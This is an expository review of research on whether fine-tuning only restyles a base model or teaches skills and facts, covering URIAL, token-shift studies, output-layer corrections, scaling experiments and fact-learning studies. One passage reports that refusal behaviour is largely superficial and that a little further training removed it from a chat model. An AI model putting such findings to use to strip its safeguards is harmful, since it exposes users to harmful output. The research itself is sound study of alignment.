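The two near ties are with models that Lin and colleagues had used. Much of the gap for the other models comes from the second turn. The GPT-4 base model scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the tuned version scored 8.96 and 9.03. This is probably partly because each of URIAL's examples contains only one exchange. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73. Adding more single-turn examples raised the first-turn score, which levelled off somewhere between 10 and 30 examples.

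These gaps do not refute the style reading, because the official versions were trained on far more examples than fit in a prompt and might have learned more style from them. For a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues either put examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same number of examples from the same collection. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods gave almost the same first-turn score up to 50 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt. Fine-tuning did clearly better on the second turn, even though both methods used single-exchange examples. So for one exchange, a prompt can supply most of what a small fine-tuning set teaches, but fine-tuning carries over better to situations the examples did not cover.

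It is also unclear how much of URIAL's success comes from its prompt rather than its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and applied a penalty for repetition. With the same settings and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt. In one way this supports the view that post-training changes only style, since the base model needs even less help than Lin and colleagues thought.

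The token test doesn't measure how probable a model's first choice is. It can count a token as unshifted whether its probability is 40% or 99%, but a model that samples tokens according to their probabilities will depart from that choice 60% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second. When Zhao and colleagues made the sampling more random, the untuned model's answers became worse and the tuned model's hardly changed, so part of what fine-tuning does is make good first choices more reliable.

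Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of the prompt mattered. When they kept the three sample answers but deleted the questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.83, compared with 6.95 with the complete examples and 6.25 with no examples. The model was evidently picking up the style of a good answer. But when they paired the questions with answers from an unrelated category, the score fell to 3.73, so examples in the wrong style are worse than none.

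### Few tokens with large effects

Lin and colleagues found that tuning shifts few token positions, and they infer from this and from the kind of words at those positions that its effect is superficial. This assumes that a rare change to a stylistic word makes little difference to the answer, which URIAL does not establish.

This premise is false in the coat example. The only shifted token is "To", which anyone would call a stylistic word, yet it turns a wrong answer of $96 into the right answer of $100. The same can happen without arithmetic. Suppose someone asks whether it is all right to repot an orchid in bloom. The base model writes "Yes, you can repot it at any time" and stops. The tuned model writes the same sentence and adds "However, it will probably drop its flowers, so wait until they fade." Given the word "However", the base model might predict every later token too, but the two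 answers give different advice.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula that shows what a count of tokens leaves out. Their subject is the chance that a finished answer has some desired property, such as being safe. Being correct will do just as well. For one question and small changes in the model's probabilities, the formula is:

ΔP(success) ≈ Σₗ Σₒ P(o) × Σₜ P(success | o, t) × ΔP(t | o)

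Here l is a position in the answer, o is a possible opening (the text before that position) and t is a possible next token. The effect of making a token more likely depends on how often the model reaches the opening before it and how the answer tends to turn out after that token.

Suppose the base model gets the coat's price right 90% of the time when its answer starts with "To" and 10% of the time when it starts with "$". If tuning moves 80 percentage points of probability from "$" to "To", accuracy rises by 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 64 points. If tuning moves as much probability from "The coat" to "It" in the last sentence, the token test gives that change the same weight as the first, but accuracy stays the same because the answer is equally likely to be right either way.

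Huang and colleagues remark that earlier tokens typically count for more, since any particular opening becomes less probable as it gets longer. That holds for a single opening, but summed over all openings, every position has the same total weight, apart from the effect of answers that have already ended. An early token is therefore decisive only when it changes how well the rest of the answer is likely to go, as when the model starts working through a problem instead of immediately giving a figure. Choosing "Hello" over "Hi" presumably has no such effect.

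Research on reasoning models shows that shifting a few tokens can have a large effect. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the base model Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems in two ways and then measured rank shifts much as Lin and colleagues had. Reinforcement learning shifted few tokens, mainly logical connectives such as "But" and "So". Supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions shifted many more, including many irrelevant to the task. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 13.0% to 55.7%, slightly more than the 52.0% that supervised fine-tuning achieved, even though a count of shifts would make it the more superficial method.

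That is a correlation, and the few shifted tokens might have been a by-product of some deeper change. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) tested whether those tokens cause the gain. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, one using a more restrictive recipe called SimpleRL and the other a less restrictive one called DAPO. The base model's probabilities were nearly identical to the SimpleRL version's at over 98% of positions, and to the DAPO version's at over 83%.

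The team then had the base model write solutions to the 2024 AIME, but let the trained model choose the token wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. The base model scored 8.2% alone. When the SimpleRL version replaced an average of 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the text, the score rose to over 25%, about the same as that version scored by itself. With the DAPO version, 280 replacements, or 7.8% of the text, raised the score to over 44%. In the reverse experiment, putting 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the SimpleRL version's solutions lowered accuracy from 25.5% to the base model's level.

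Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable, and some would seem interchangeable with the originals to a human reader, but even the first few replacements in a solution had a measurable effect. It is therefore hard to argue that only style has changed on the grounds that the shifted tokens are few or look harmless.

A defender of the style reading can point out that the base model wrote at least nine tenths of each improved solution. At positions where the two models differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was also among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. But in this experiment the trained model determines both where to step in and what to write there, which may be what it has learned. A club player would win far more often if a grandmaster chose three moves in each game. Even if the club player had considered all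 three moves, we wouldn't say that the two players differ only in style.

The training method also affects how far the new choices are from the base model's shortlist. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports on a method called RLRT, using 30 mathematics problems that the base model solved at most twice in eight attempts. Tokens that the base model had given a probability below 0.1% became the first choice over ten times as often with RLRT as with the other methods compared.

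### Changing only the output layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) define superficial knowledge by the part of the network that has to change, so they don't have to decide which words are stylistic. A language model's inner layers turn the text so far into a vector h, a list of numbers. The output layer then multiplies h by a matrix W to give every possible next token a score. Chen and colleagues count a change as superficial if adding a correction to W can reproduce it without changing the inner layers, and therefore the way the model processes text.

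To find the correction, they ran a base model and its tuned version on the same text and adjusted only W until the base model's probabilities were as close as possible to the tuned model's. They used the tuned model's outputs as the target so that no knowledge would come in from elsewhere. The questions came from four benchmarks, and they tested the result on other questions from the same benchmarks. TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the scores here give the share of answers that were both true and informative. AdvBench has harmful requests, and the scores give the share of answers with the worst possible rating for harm. Each cell shows the base model, the base model with a new output layer and the fully tuned model, in that order:

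| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | AdvBench (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7%, 14.0%, 23.0% | 34%, 66%, 68% | 66%, 0%, 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6%, 22.6%, 32.4% | 23%, 55%, 71% | 80%, 0%, 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4%, 27.7%, 44.0% | 33%, 64%, 75% | 92%, 12%, 6% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8%, 67.0%, 72.3% | 40%, 65%, 74% | 29%, 0%, 0% |

On the fourth benchmark, for toxic language, the new output layer reduced the score to zero in every model, as full tuning did. Refusing harmful requests and avoiding abuse therefore seem almost entirely superficial in this sense. This behaviour is also easy to remove and restore. After a little further training, the chat version of Llama 2 7B gave maximally harmful answers to 96% of the requests. A correction of the same general kind, extracted beforehand, reduced this to 8%.

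On TruthfulQA, the output layer accounts for between two thirds and nearly all of the improvement from tuning, though the test had only 100 questions, so a two-point gap is a difference of two answers. On mathematics it accounts for much less. Chen and colleagues report a share of 58%, but that figure is for the two Llama models. The same calculation gives about 38% for Qwen and 25% for Mistral.

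They also tried LIMA's approach on these models, which partly makes up for the lack of mathematics scores from Zhou and colleagues. It raised GSM8K accuracy by 2 points for Llama 2 7B and by 5 for the 13B model, but lowered it from 63.8% to 49.1% for Qwen and from 22.4% to 1.4% for Mistral. Training on a small set of stylish answers can evidently make a model worse at arithmetic, or at least worse at showing the arithmetic it can do.

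One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows a change from tuning that the new output layer fails to capture. The problem asks for the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model adds the three prices and gets $203. With the new output layer, it opens with "To find the total cost" and correctly calculates $204, $160 and $330, but adds them up to $894. The tuned model gets the correct total, $694. Even when given the tuned model's correct working, the base model assigned a higher probability to 8 than to the 6 the tuned model wrote. The token test counts this difference as a single marginal or shifted position, even though it determines whether the answer is right.

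The example also shows how much Chen and colleagues count as style. The new output layer made the model set out its work in steps, and they treat this as restyling. In another problem, an alarm rings 4 times, then three times as long, then half as long as that. The base model keeps adding numbers until it gets to 89. With the new output layer, it begins "Let's break this down step by step" and gets the correct total, 22. They attribute this success to style too. If style includes only changes that don't affect correctness, even less of the improvement in mathematics is superficial.

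Like Lin and colleagues, they found the largest differences at the start of an answer. The new output layer removed almost all of the difference in roughly the first ten tokens and did less well on later tokens. So the early tokens matter a great deal, but tuning's effect on them is also the easiest to imitate.

The study's best support for the style reading comes from moving a correction between models. Chen and colleagues built a version of the correction that works on a model's token scores instead of its internal vector, extracted it from the 7B Llama model and applied it to the 13B one. The larger model's TruthfulQA score rose from 23% to 55%, as much as with its own correction. Its GSM8K score rose by 10.2 points, compared with only 7.4 for the smaller model using the same correction. The additional correct answers can hardly have come from the smaller model, so the larger one probably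 already had the arithmetic ability and needed the correction to use it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely but not entirely superficial, and that the rest involves reasoning and using the whole context. However, they count as superficial whatever a correction to the output layer can achieve, which doesn't quite match the distinction between style and content. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the correction has well over a hundred million adjustable parameters, enough to bring out a fact that the inner layers had encoded but the old output layer would have missed. Rhymed verse, on the other hand, is clearly a matter of style, but writing it requires planning several words ahead, which a new output layer might not make possible. The part of the improvement that the output layer misses could therefore include some difficult style as well as skill. *Operationalising the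 Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* later replaced the search for a dividing line inside the network with a measure of how much one has to add to a base model to get the result.

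## The case that post-training teaches skills and facts

Lin and colleagues had conceded that tuning might still be necessary for mathematics and coding. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) focused mainly on such tasks in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned base models on growing numbers of examples and scored them on benchmarks with checkable answers. Scores kept rising well beyond the thousand examples LIMA had used, and they concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

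They divide the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that a model learns all its knowledge in pretraining. The second is that post-training is largely about style and teaches no new capabilities. The third is that a small number of examples can "saturate" a model's performance on a given task, so that more examples would not improve it.

Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", so a few facts learned in fine-tuning would refute the first claim but not theirs. Their corollary is that a small set of examples can "sufficiently tune" a model, not that it brings the model to its best score on a task. A model can be a good enough assistant even if more training would still improve its algebra. The saturation reading has some basis in their paper, because they found that 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers did not improve helpfulness grades, though that result covers only one kind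 of data and one kind of grade.

The second claim is closest to the original definition and the hardest to test. Rising scores are enough to refute saturation, but to show that post-training teaches new capabilities, one also has to show that the rise comes from something the base model could not already do.

### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra and colleagues used four kinds of task, each with its own training examples: 7,500 problems from GSM8K, 10,000 coding exercises, 2,700 factual questions from SubQA, and two collections of instructions. The SubQA test questions take two steps to answer. For example, to say which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, the model has to identify Shirley Temple and then recall that she was Chief of Protocol.

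The team started from base models because the makers of the tuned versions had probably trained them on similar tasks already. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, as far as the data went, and also scored each model with no training. For some tasks they added larger Llama models, with up to 70 billion parameters. They then fitted a power law to the scores:

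P = a × D^(1/b)

Here P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants for each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, so using ten times as many examples multiplies the score by about 1.35. The curve rises from about 36% at 100 examples to 62% at 7,500. On coding, where b is 23.43, using ten times as many examples multiplies the same model's score by only 1.1.

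The formula summarises the range the team measured and cannot hold far outside it. With no examples it predicts a score of zero, whatever the base model can do, and with about 280,000 it predicts a perfect score on GSM8K for Llama 3 8B. Models given more examples also received more updates to their weights, so some of the improvement may come from longer training and not from the additional examples. Each model went through its examples three times, in smaller batches when there were fewer, which works out at 150 updates for 100 examples, 375 for 1,000 and about 1,400 for 7,500.

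Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation for the improvement from more examples. Zhang, Da and colleagues (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024) suspected that some models had been trained on GSM8K's test questions. They commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and found that accuracy was up to 8% lower on them. Raghavendra and colleagues tested their fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B on GSM1k, and more fine-tuning examples helped in much the same way as on GSM8K.

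The IFEval results count against the view that models learn format quickly. Many of the benchmark's instructions are about format, such as a required number of words or bullet points. One of the two training collections, Conifer, has prompts full of such constraints. With Conifer, the fitted curve for Llama 3 8B rises from about 46% at 100 examples to 64% at 5,000. The other collection, Dolly, has everyday questions like how to start running. Using ten times as many examples raises the score by about a tenth with Dolly, half as much as with Conifer. A model can apparently adopt one fixed format after a few examples but still need thousands to learn to produce whatever format a user asks for.

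### Preferred answers and correct answers

Another of their experiments bears on how Zhou and colleagues evaluated LIMA. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself. They measured the accuracy of both models and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, choose between their answers, with the instructions that Zhou and colleagues had used for their comparisons.

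| | GSM8K | SubQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after LIMA examples | 14.7% | 21% |
| Accuracy after task examples | 46.5% | 36% |
| Judge preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer | 84.4% | 20% |
| Judge preferred the task-trained model's answer | 0.24% | 57% |
| Judge preferred neither | 14.2% | 23% |

On GSM8K, the judge hardly ever preferred the task-trained model, which was the more accurate one. The two models' accuracies differ by 31.8 percentage points, so the task-trained model must have been right where the LIMA-trained model was wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. The judge chose the LIMA-trained model's answer on all but 15.6% of the problems, so it must have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16%.

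The task-trained model's odd style is probably the main reason. In the GSM8K training examples, the solution includes the question "How many clips did Natalia sell in May?", followed by two asterisks and the answer that she sold "48/2 = 48/2 = 24 clips". It ends with four hash signs and a number. Someone choosing between two replies from an assistant might well dislike this style. The judge was instructed to choose the better response, which need not be the correct one. It preferred the more accurate model on SubQA, so its preferences don't always conflict with accuracy, but they aren't a reliable measure of it.

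The 14.7% score may also somewhat understate the LIMA-trained model's arithmetic ability. Zhang and colleagues explain that the standard scoring program takes the last number in an answer, so it would read "That fills 15 cartons with all 75 eggs" as 75 rather than 15. They checked some answers by hand and found that such cases made little difference to their results, but their prompts included five worked examples showing the expected format, and the LIMA-trained model was given none.

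Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, had already found a similar weakness in human judges. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on people's conversations with ChatGPT. On 255 new prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the fine-tuned models did no better than the base models, and sometimes worse, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving.

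Training had made the model's answers more like ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT used a list, the untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained version did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. The imitation model gives an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT does, but the content is wrong throughout. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that crowd workers missed such errors because they lacked the expertise or time to find them. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

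These results weaken the inference from "people like LIMA's answers almost as much" to "LIMA has almost the same capabilities", because people can come to like a model's answers much more without the answers becoming any more accurate. The results don't show that LIMA's answers were bad, since people's preferences are a sensible way to judge a letter or a piece of advice.

Gudibande and colleagues nevertheless agree with the hypothesis's central idea that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining, and they think light fine-tuning teaches the model "to extract its own knowledge". But narrow training did raise a benchmark score in their experiments. They trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, and its score on that benchmark rose from 20% to 27%. Training on the general conversations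 instead lowered it to 15%. The seven-point gain does not necessarily mean that the model learned new facts, because Touvron and colleagues had raised the largest LLaMA's score on the same benchmark by 16 points just by putting examples in the prompt.

### Sorting errors into format and reasoning

To find out what additional task examples improve, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers that Llama 3 8B and 70B gave after training on 0, 100 and 1,000 examples and on the full set. They used GPT-4o to check each one for format errors and, separately, for reasoning errors. On GSM8K, they also had it check for arithmetic errors. One answer could contain several kinds of error.

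Format errors fell with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. The team takes this to mean that a few examples teach style, as the hypothesis predicts, while larger sets improve reasoning. They also report that reasoning errors closely track total mistakes, with an r² for the smaller model of 0.98 on GSM8K and 0.99 on SubQA, compared with 0.93 and 0.83 for format errors.

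These correlations are weak evidence. Each is based on only four stages of training, and the team counted errors only in wrong answers. If almost every wrong answer to a word problem contains a reasoning error, the number of reasoning errors will fall with the number of wrong answers, whatever causes the improvement.

GPT-4o was probably a reliable judge of format, because the format was simple. On GSM8K it had to check for an explanation followed by four hash signs and the final answer, which a short program could do. The team's published prompt does not mention the hash signs, so it gave an untrained model no indication that it should write them.

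The judge's verdicts on reasoning are less certain. On GSM8K, it was told that the answer was incorrect, which could bias it towards finding fault in the steps. Raghavendra and colleagues do not report checking its verdicts against those of human markers. Marking solutions is also a different task from solving problems. *MR-GSM8K* (2023), a benchmark for marking, gives separate scores for recognising that a solution is wrong, finding the first wrong step and explaining the error.

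On SubQA, the category includes errors of both reasoning and knowledge. A model that names the wrong actress has made an error in an intermediate step, even if the rest of its reasoning is sound. The training data may contain such errors too. For example, the team's sample answer to the question about Shirley Temple wrongly gives her position as Chief of Staff.

Even a perfect judge could not tell what caused an error. In the egg problem discussed earlier, a base model answered "17", but reached the right answer, 15, when its reply began with the working. A judge would record two errors in the first answer: a format error, because the working is missing, and a reasoning error, because the model did not account for the broken eggs. If fine-tuning then taught the model to write out its working first, both errors would disappear. The drop in reasoning errors would look like better reasoning,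 although the model had only learned to put its working before its answer.

This does not explain why errors kept falling after the first 100 examples, when the models were already writing in the expected format. That later improvement is the study's best evidence that fine-tuning teaches a skill. The strength of that evidence depends on what the same base models could do without fine-tuning.

### What a prompt gets from the same models

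Raghavendra and colleagues allow for a weaker conclusion when they write that models can improve their reasoning during post-training, "or learn to apply it effectively". If a model only learns to apply reasoning it already has, a good prompt should bring out much of the same ability.

They put no worked examples in their prompts, to separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of such examples. According to Zhang and colleagues, the standard practice for GSM8K is to include five. With five, the Llama 3 8B base model scores 56.0% in Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) and 55.3% in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Both scores are higher than the 46.5% from fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. On the fitted curve, fine-tuning takes about 3,300 examples to reach 56%.

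Similar figures exist for the other two small models. *Qwen2 Technical Report* gives 52.2% for Mistral 7B, and *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on that family of models, gives 14.6% for the 7B version. The last three columns below come from the fitted curves, so they differ slightly from the measured scores:

| Base model | Prompted, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on 100 | Fine-tuned on 1,000 | Fine-tuned on 7,500 |
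|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 56.0% | 36% | 48% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.2% | 21% | 33% | 49% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.6% | 10% | 15% | 22% |

With a suitable prompt, Llama 3 8B could already do most of what fine-tuning appeared to teach it. Fine-tuning on the full training set raised its score about six points above the prompted score. Mistral 7B gained nothing over prompting, though the two teams may have used different versions of the model. The best evidence for a new skill comes from Llama 2 7B, the weakest of the three models, which scored about 50% higher after full training than with a prompt.

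Differences of a few points mean little here because the settings varied. Raghavendra and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness and penalised repetition, and that penalty could well harm solutions that have to repeat numbers. Their fine-tuned models might have scored higher under the settings used for the published figures.

A base model's score is also an imperfect measure of what it learned from ordinary text, because pretraining can include instruction data that developers would normally use in post-training. Alibaba mixed such data into the pretraining of Qwen2, whose 7B base model scores 79.9% on GSM8K. That score doesn't show that the model would have done as well without the instruction data.

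The comparison also counts partly against the hypothesis. If Llama 3 8B can solve over half of the problems with a good prompt, its 14.7% score after training on LIMA's examples means those examples failed to bring out an ability it had. Chen and colleagues similarly found that LIMA's approach lowered the GSM8K scores of two of their four models.

### News from after the training cutoff

Facts offer a cleaner test than skills, because a model cannot have learned in pretraining about an event that had not yet happened. Raghavendra and colleagues compiled Facts100, a collection of 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data end. Each event came with two questions. One asked about the event directly, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The other needed a further step, such as who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

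They tested the base model and a version that they had first fine-tuned on SubQA's questions, which contain no news from after the cutoff. They introduced the events in two ways. In one, they fine-tuned the model on the direct questions, with a statement of the event and the answer as the response. In the other, they left the weights alone and put the relevant event in the prompt. With 100 events, the scores are both counts and percentages:

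| | Base model | Model trained on SubQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, no new information | 8 | 32 |
| Direct questions, after fine-tuning on the events | 65 | 81 |
| Direct questions, event in the prompt | 49 | 86 |
| Two-step questions, no new information | 12 | 27 |
| Two-step questions, after fine-tuning on the events | 37 | 55 |
| Two-step questions, event in the prompt | 34 | 71 |

The direct questions are a weak test of fine-tuning because the model trained on those same questions. The two-step questions are a better test because the model has to use the event in a way it has not practised. The base model's score on these rose from 12 to 37, so fine-tuning taught it some facts that it could use. This refutes the claim that a model learns its knowledge entirely in pretraining. It is only slight evidence against the claim that a model learns its knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining,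 because 100 events add very little to what a model learns from trillions of tokens.

Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that prior training in reasoning makes a model better at learning new facts. Their figures for fine-tuning don't support this. Fine-tuning on new events raised the base model's score on direct questions by 57 points, and raised the score of the model already trained on SubQA reasoning data by 49. On two-step questions the gains were 25 and 28 points respectively. The SubQA-trained model ended with higher scores mainly because its scores were already higher before it was trained on the events.

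That head start is puzzling, because neither model should have been able to answer the questions. Some events may have been easy to guess, or may have been in the pretraining data despite the stated cutoff. Training on SubQA raised the score on direct questions from 8 to 32 without supplying any of the facts, so the model must have made better use of information it already had, or put its answers in a form that the grader accepted.

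Prior training clearly helped when the event was in the prompt. The base model gained 22 points on two-step questions, and the SubQA-trained model gained 44. This is an improvement in using a fact given in the prompt, which does not require the model to store anything new.

Part of even this improvement was probably stylistic. The base model answered only 49 of the 100 direct questions correctly when its prompt contained the event, and it is hard to believe that it could not understand the other 51. GPT-4o graded the answers and was told to reject any that merely listed things or wrote about the question without answering it, as base models often do. When the team first fine-tuned the base model on LIMA's examples, its score on two-step questions with the event in the prompt rose from 34 to 48. General practice in answering questions therefore closed 14 points of the 37-point gap between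 the two models. The other 23 could reflect skill in combining facts or familiarity with SubQA's step-by-step format.

### Facts the model did not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) examined how models learn facts on a larger scale. They used a mid-sized base version of Google's PaLM 2 and short questions built from the database Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?". They counted any factually incorrect answer as a hallucination, and were especially interested in wrong answers to questions the model could have answered before fine-tuning.

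To decide what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four sample questions and answers. For every prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

| Category | Definition | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right with every prompt | 24% |
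| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | The most probable answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% |

This definition of knowledge is generous. When the model was asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, its most probable answers included film director and actor, and its samples included musician and journalist. Journalist is correct, so the fact counts as weakly known, but a model that guessed common professions could have done as well. The unknown category is more reliable, because the model answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly after training, whichever examples Gekhman and colleagues trained it on.

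Researchers fine-tuned a model on training sets of equal size that contained different shares of facts it didn't already know, then tested it on other questions. The model learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones. Its test scores peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving the unknown examples out of the training set made almost no difference to the scores.

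After 50 passes the model could answer every training question, including those with unknown facts, but it did worse on the test. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the relation with a linear formula:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

When the training set had only unknown facts, test accuracy fell from a peak of 37.5% to 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts the model had known well, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The damage extended to kinds of question absent from the training data, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at remembering who founded an organisation. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the drop in accuracy. The model then declined to answer over 40% of the test questions, and its accuracy on the rest stayed at 61.8% however long training lasted.

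Gekhman and colleagues take the model's slow learning of unknown facts as support for the view that models get most of their facts from pretraining. But the model did eventually memorise every unknown fact in its training set. The experiment shows that adding facts by fine-tuning is inefficient and risky, which gives developers a reason to avoid it. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took such findings into account for Llama 3 and kept its fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model already knew. If developers choose examples this way, the claim that facts come from pretraining partly describes their policy.

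The same study has stronger evidence against the style reading, from a comparison of two training sets that both used short questions and short answers. The model scored 40.5% overall when trained only on highly known facts and 43.6% when trained on maybe-known ones. Roughly three quarters of the difference came from maybe-known test questions, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%, and much of the rest from weakly known ones, where it rose from 9.0% to 12.1%. A difference in style cannot explain the result, because the format was the same, and the test used different facts from the training sets. The model had apparently become better at retrieving facts it could already recall, but unreliably. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches more than style or format, even if most knowledge comes from pretraining.

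They tested a single model on short answers, and it is unclear how far the results apply to long ones. Ghosh and colleagues studied longer answers from other models and also found that fine-tuning could damage factual accuracy. They traced many false statements to words the models had copied from similar examples in their training data. This happened mostly when training changed all of a model's weights, and less with LoRA.

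Researchers still disagree about why new facts do harm. The model may learn to state things it has no basis for, or the new facts may interfere with the old ones. A follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), formulates a "forgetting law" that fits the interference explanation better. It also cites later work by Gekhman and others on facts hidden in a model and how reasoning can help the model recall them. If a model can recall more when it reasons before answering, some of the facts it missed in 170 short answers were already in its weights, and fine-tuning on them would have taught it fewer new facts than it seemed.

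## The case for measuring superficiality in bits

Much of the dispute over fine-tuning is about what the base model could already do, but nobody has said exactly what it takes for a model to have an ability. The main terms of the hypothesis also lack precise definitions. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to avoid these problems with an information reading of the hypothesis, which measures how much information someone has to add to a pretrained model before it does a task well. If a few hundred bytes are enough, nearly everything the task requires must already have been in the model.

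### Few examples, few parameters or a prompt

Supporters of the hypothesis rely on three kinds of evidence: LIMA used a thousand training examples, LoRA trains added weights that make up less than 1% of the total, and Lin and colleagues replaced training with a prompt.

Each of these results contrasts something small with something huge, but the small things come in different units, and there is no obvious way to compare a thousand examples with a million parameters. The choice of unit can also change the verdict. LIMA's training used very few examples but adjusted all 65 billion weights, so it looks superficial if one counts examples but far from superficial if one counts parameters.

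Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat each method as a way of writing a program that makes the pretrained model do the task. Such a program might contain a prompt, a set of training examples with the code to train on them, or the weights of an adapter (the small added part that LoRA trains). Every program has a length in bits, so the three kinds of evidence become comparable.

### The length of the shortest program

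A task T, in their definition, consists of the possible inputs, the possible outputs, the probability p(x) of meeting each input x, and a rule S(x, y) that scores an output y. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program P is its average over the inputs:

score(P) = Σₓ p(x) × S(x, P(x))

A program that always prints "15" gets the egg problem right, but its score on the whole task is close to zero.

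The complexity of a task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T at δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Without a language model, the program for word problems would presumably be very long, since it has to deal with ordinary English as well as arithmetic. But the program may also have free access to a model's weights, written θ:

C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

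The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task at that level of performance. A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T at δ | θ) is at most b, meaning b bits or fewer are enough to bring it to a score of δ.

These definitions extend the older idea of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. Printing a million random digits takes a program about as long as the digits themselves. Task complexity differs because it covers a whole range of inputs and allows an imperfect score.

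The hypothesis then becomes that a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable to many complex tasks of practical interest, for a relatively small b and a relatively high δ. The word "complex" excludes tasks that are easy without a model. A few lines of code can multiply two numbers, so a model that multiplies after a short prompt is no evidence for the hypothesis. A model that translates into French after a short prompt is evidence, because a program that did this without the model would be long, if only because it would need a French dictionary.

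This version makes no claim about format. It also treats performance as a matter of degree. A model might need 500 bytes to reach 70% and several megabytes to reach 80%, and both are points on the same curve. Whether a few examples bring a model to its best score is a question about only one end of that curve.

The new definition appeared in February 2026 and has not replaced the older readings. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the success of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples as evidence that reasoning ability is already in the pretrained weights, and concludes that pretraining limits performance. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the hypothesis as saying that fine-tuning mostly elicits what the model learned in pretraining, while Huang and colleagues describe it as a claim about output style. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*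 (2026) also counts bits, but uses them to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one.

### Counting the bits

In practice, a program is a Python script plus any text or weights it loads. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the bits in all of these but treat Python's libraries as part of the machine, so the library code that runs a neural network adds nothing to the program's length. A script that only runs the base model is 2,952 bits (369 bytes) long. One that also adds a prompt is 3,704 bits long, not counting the prompt itself.

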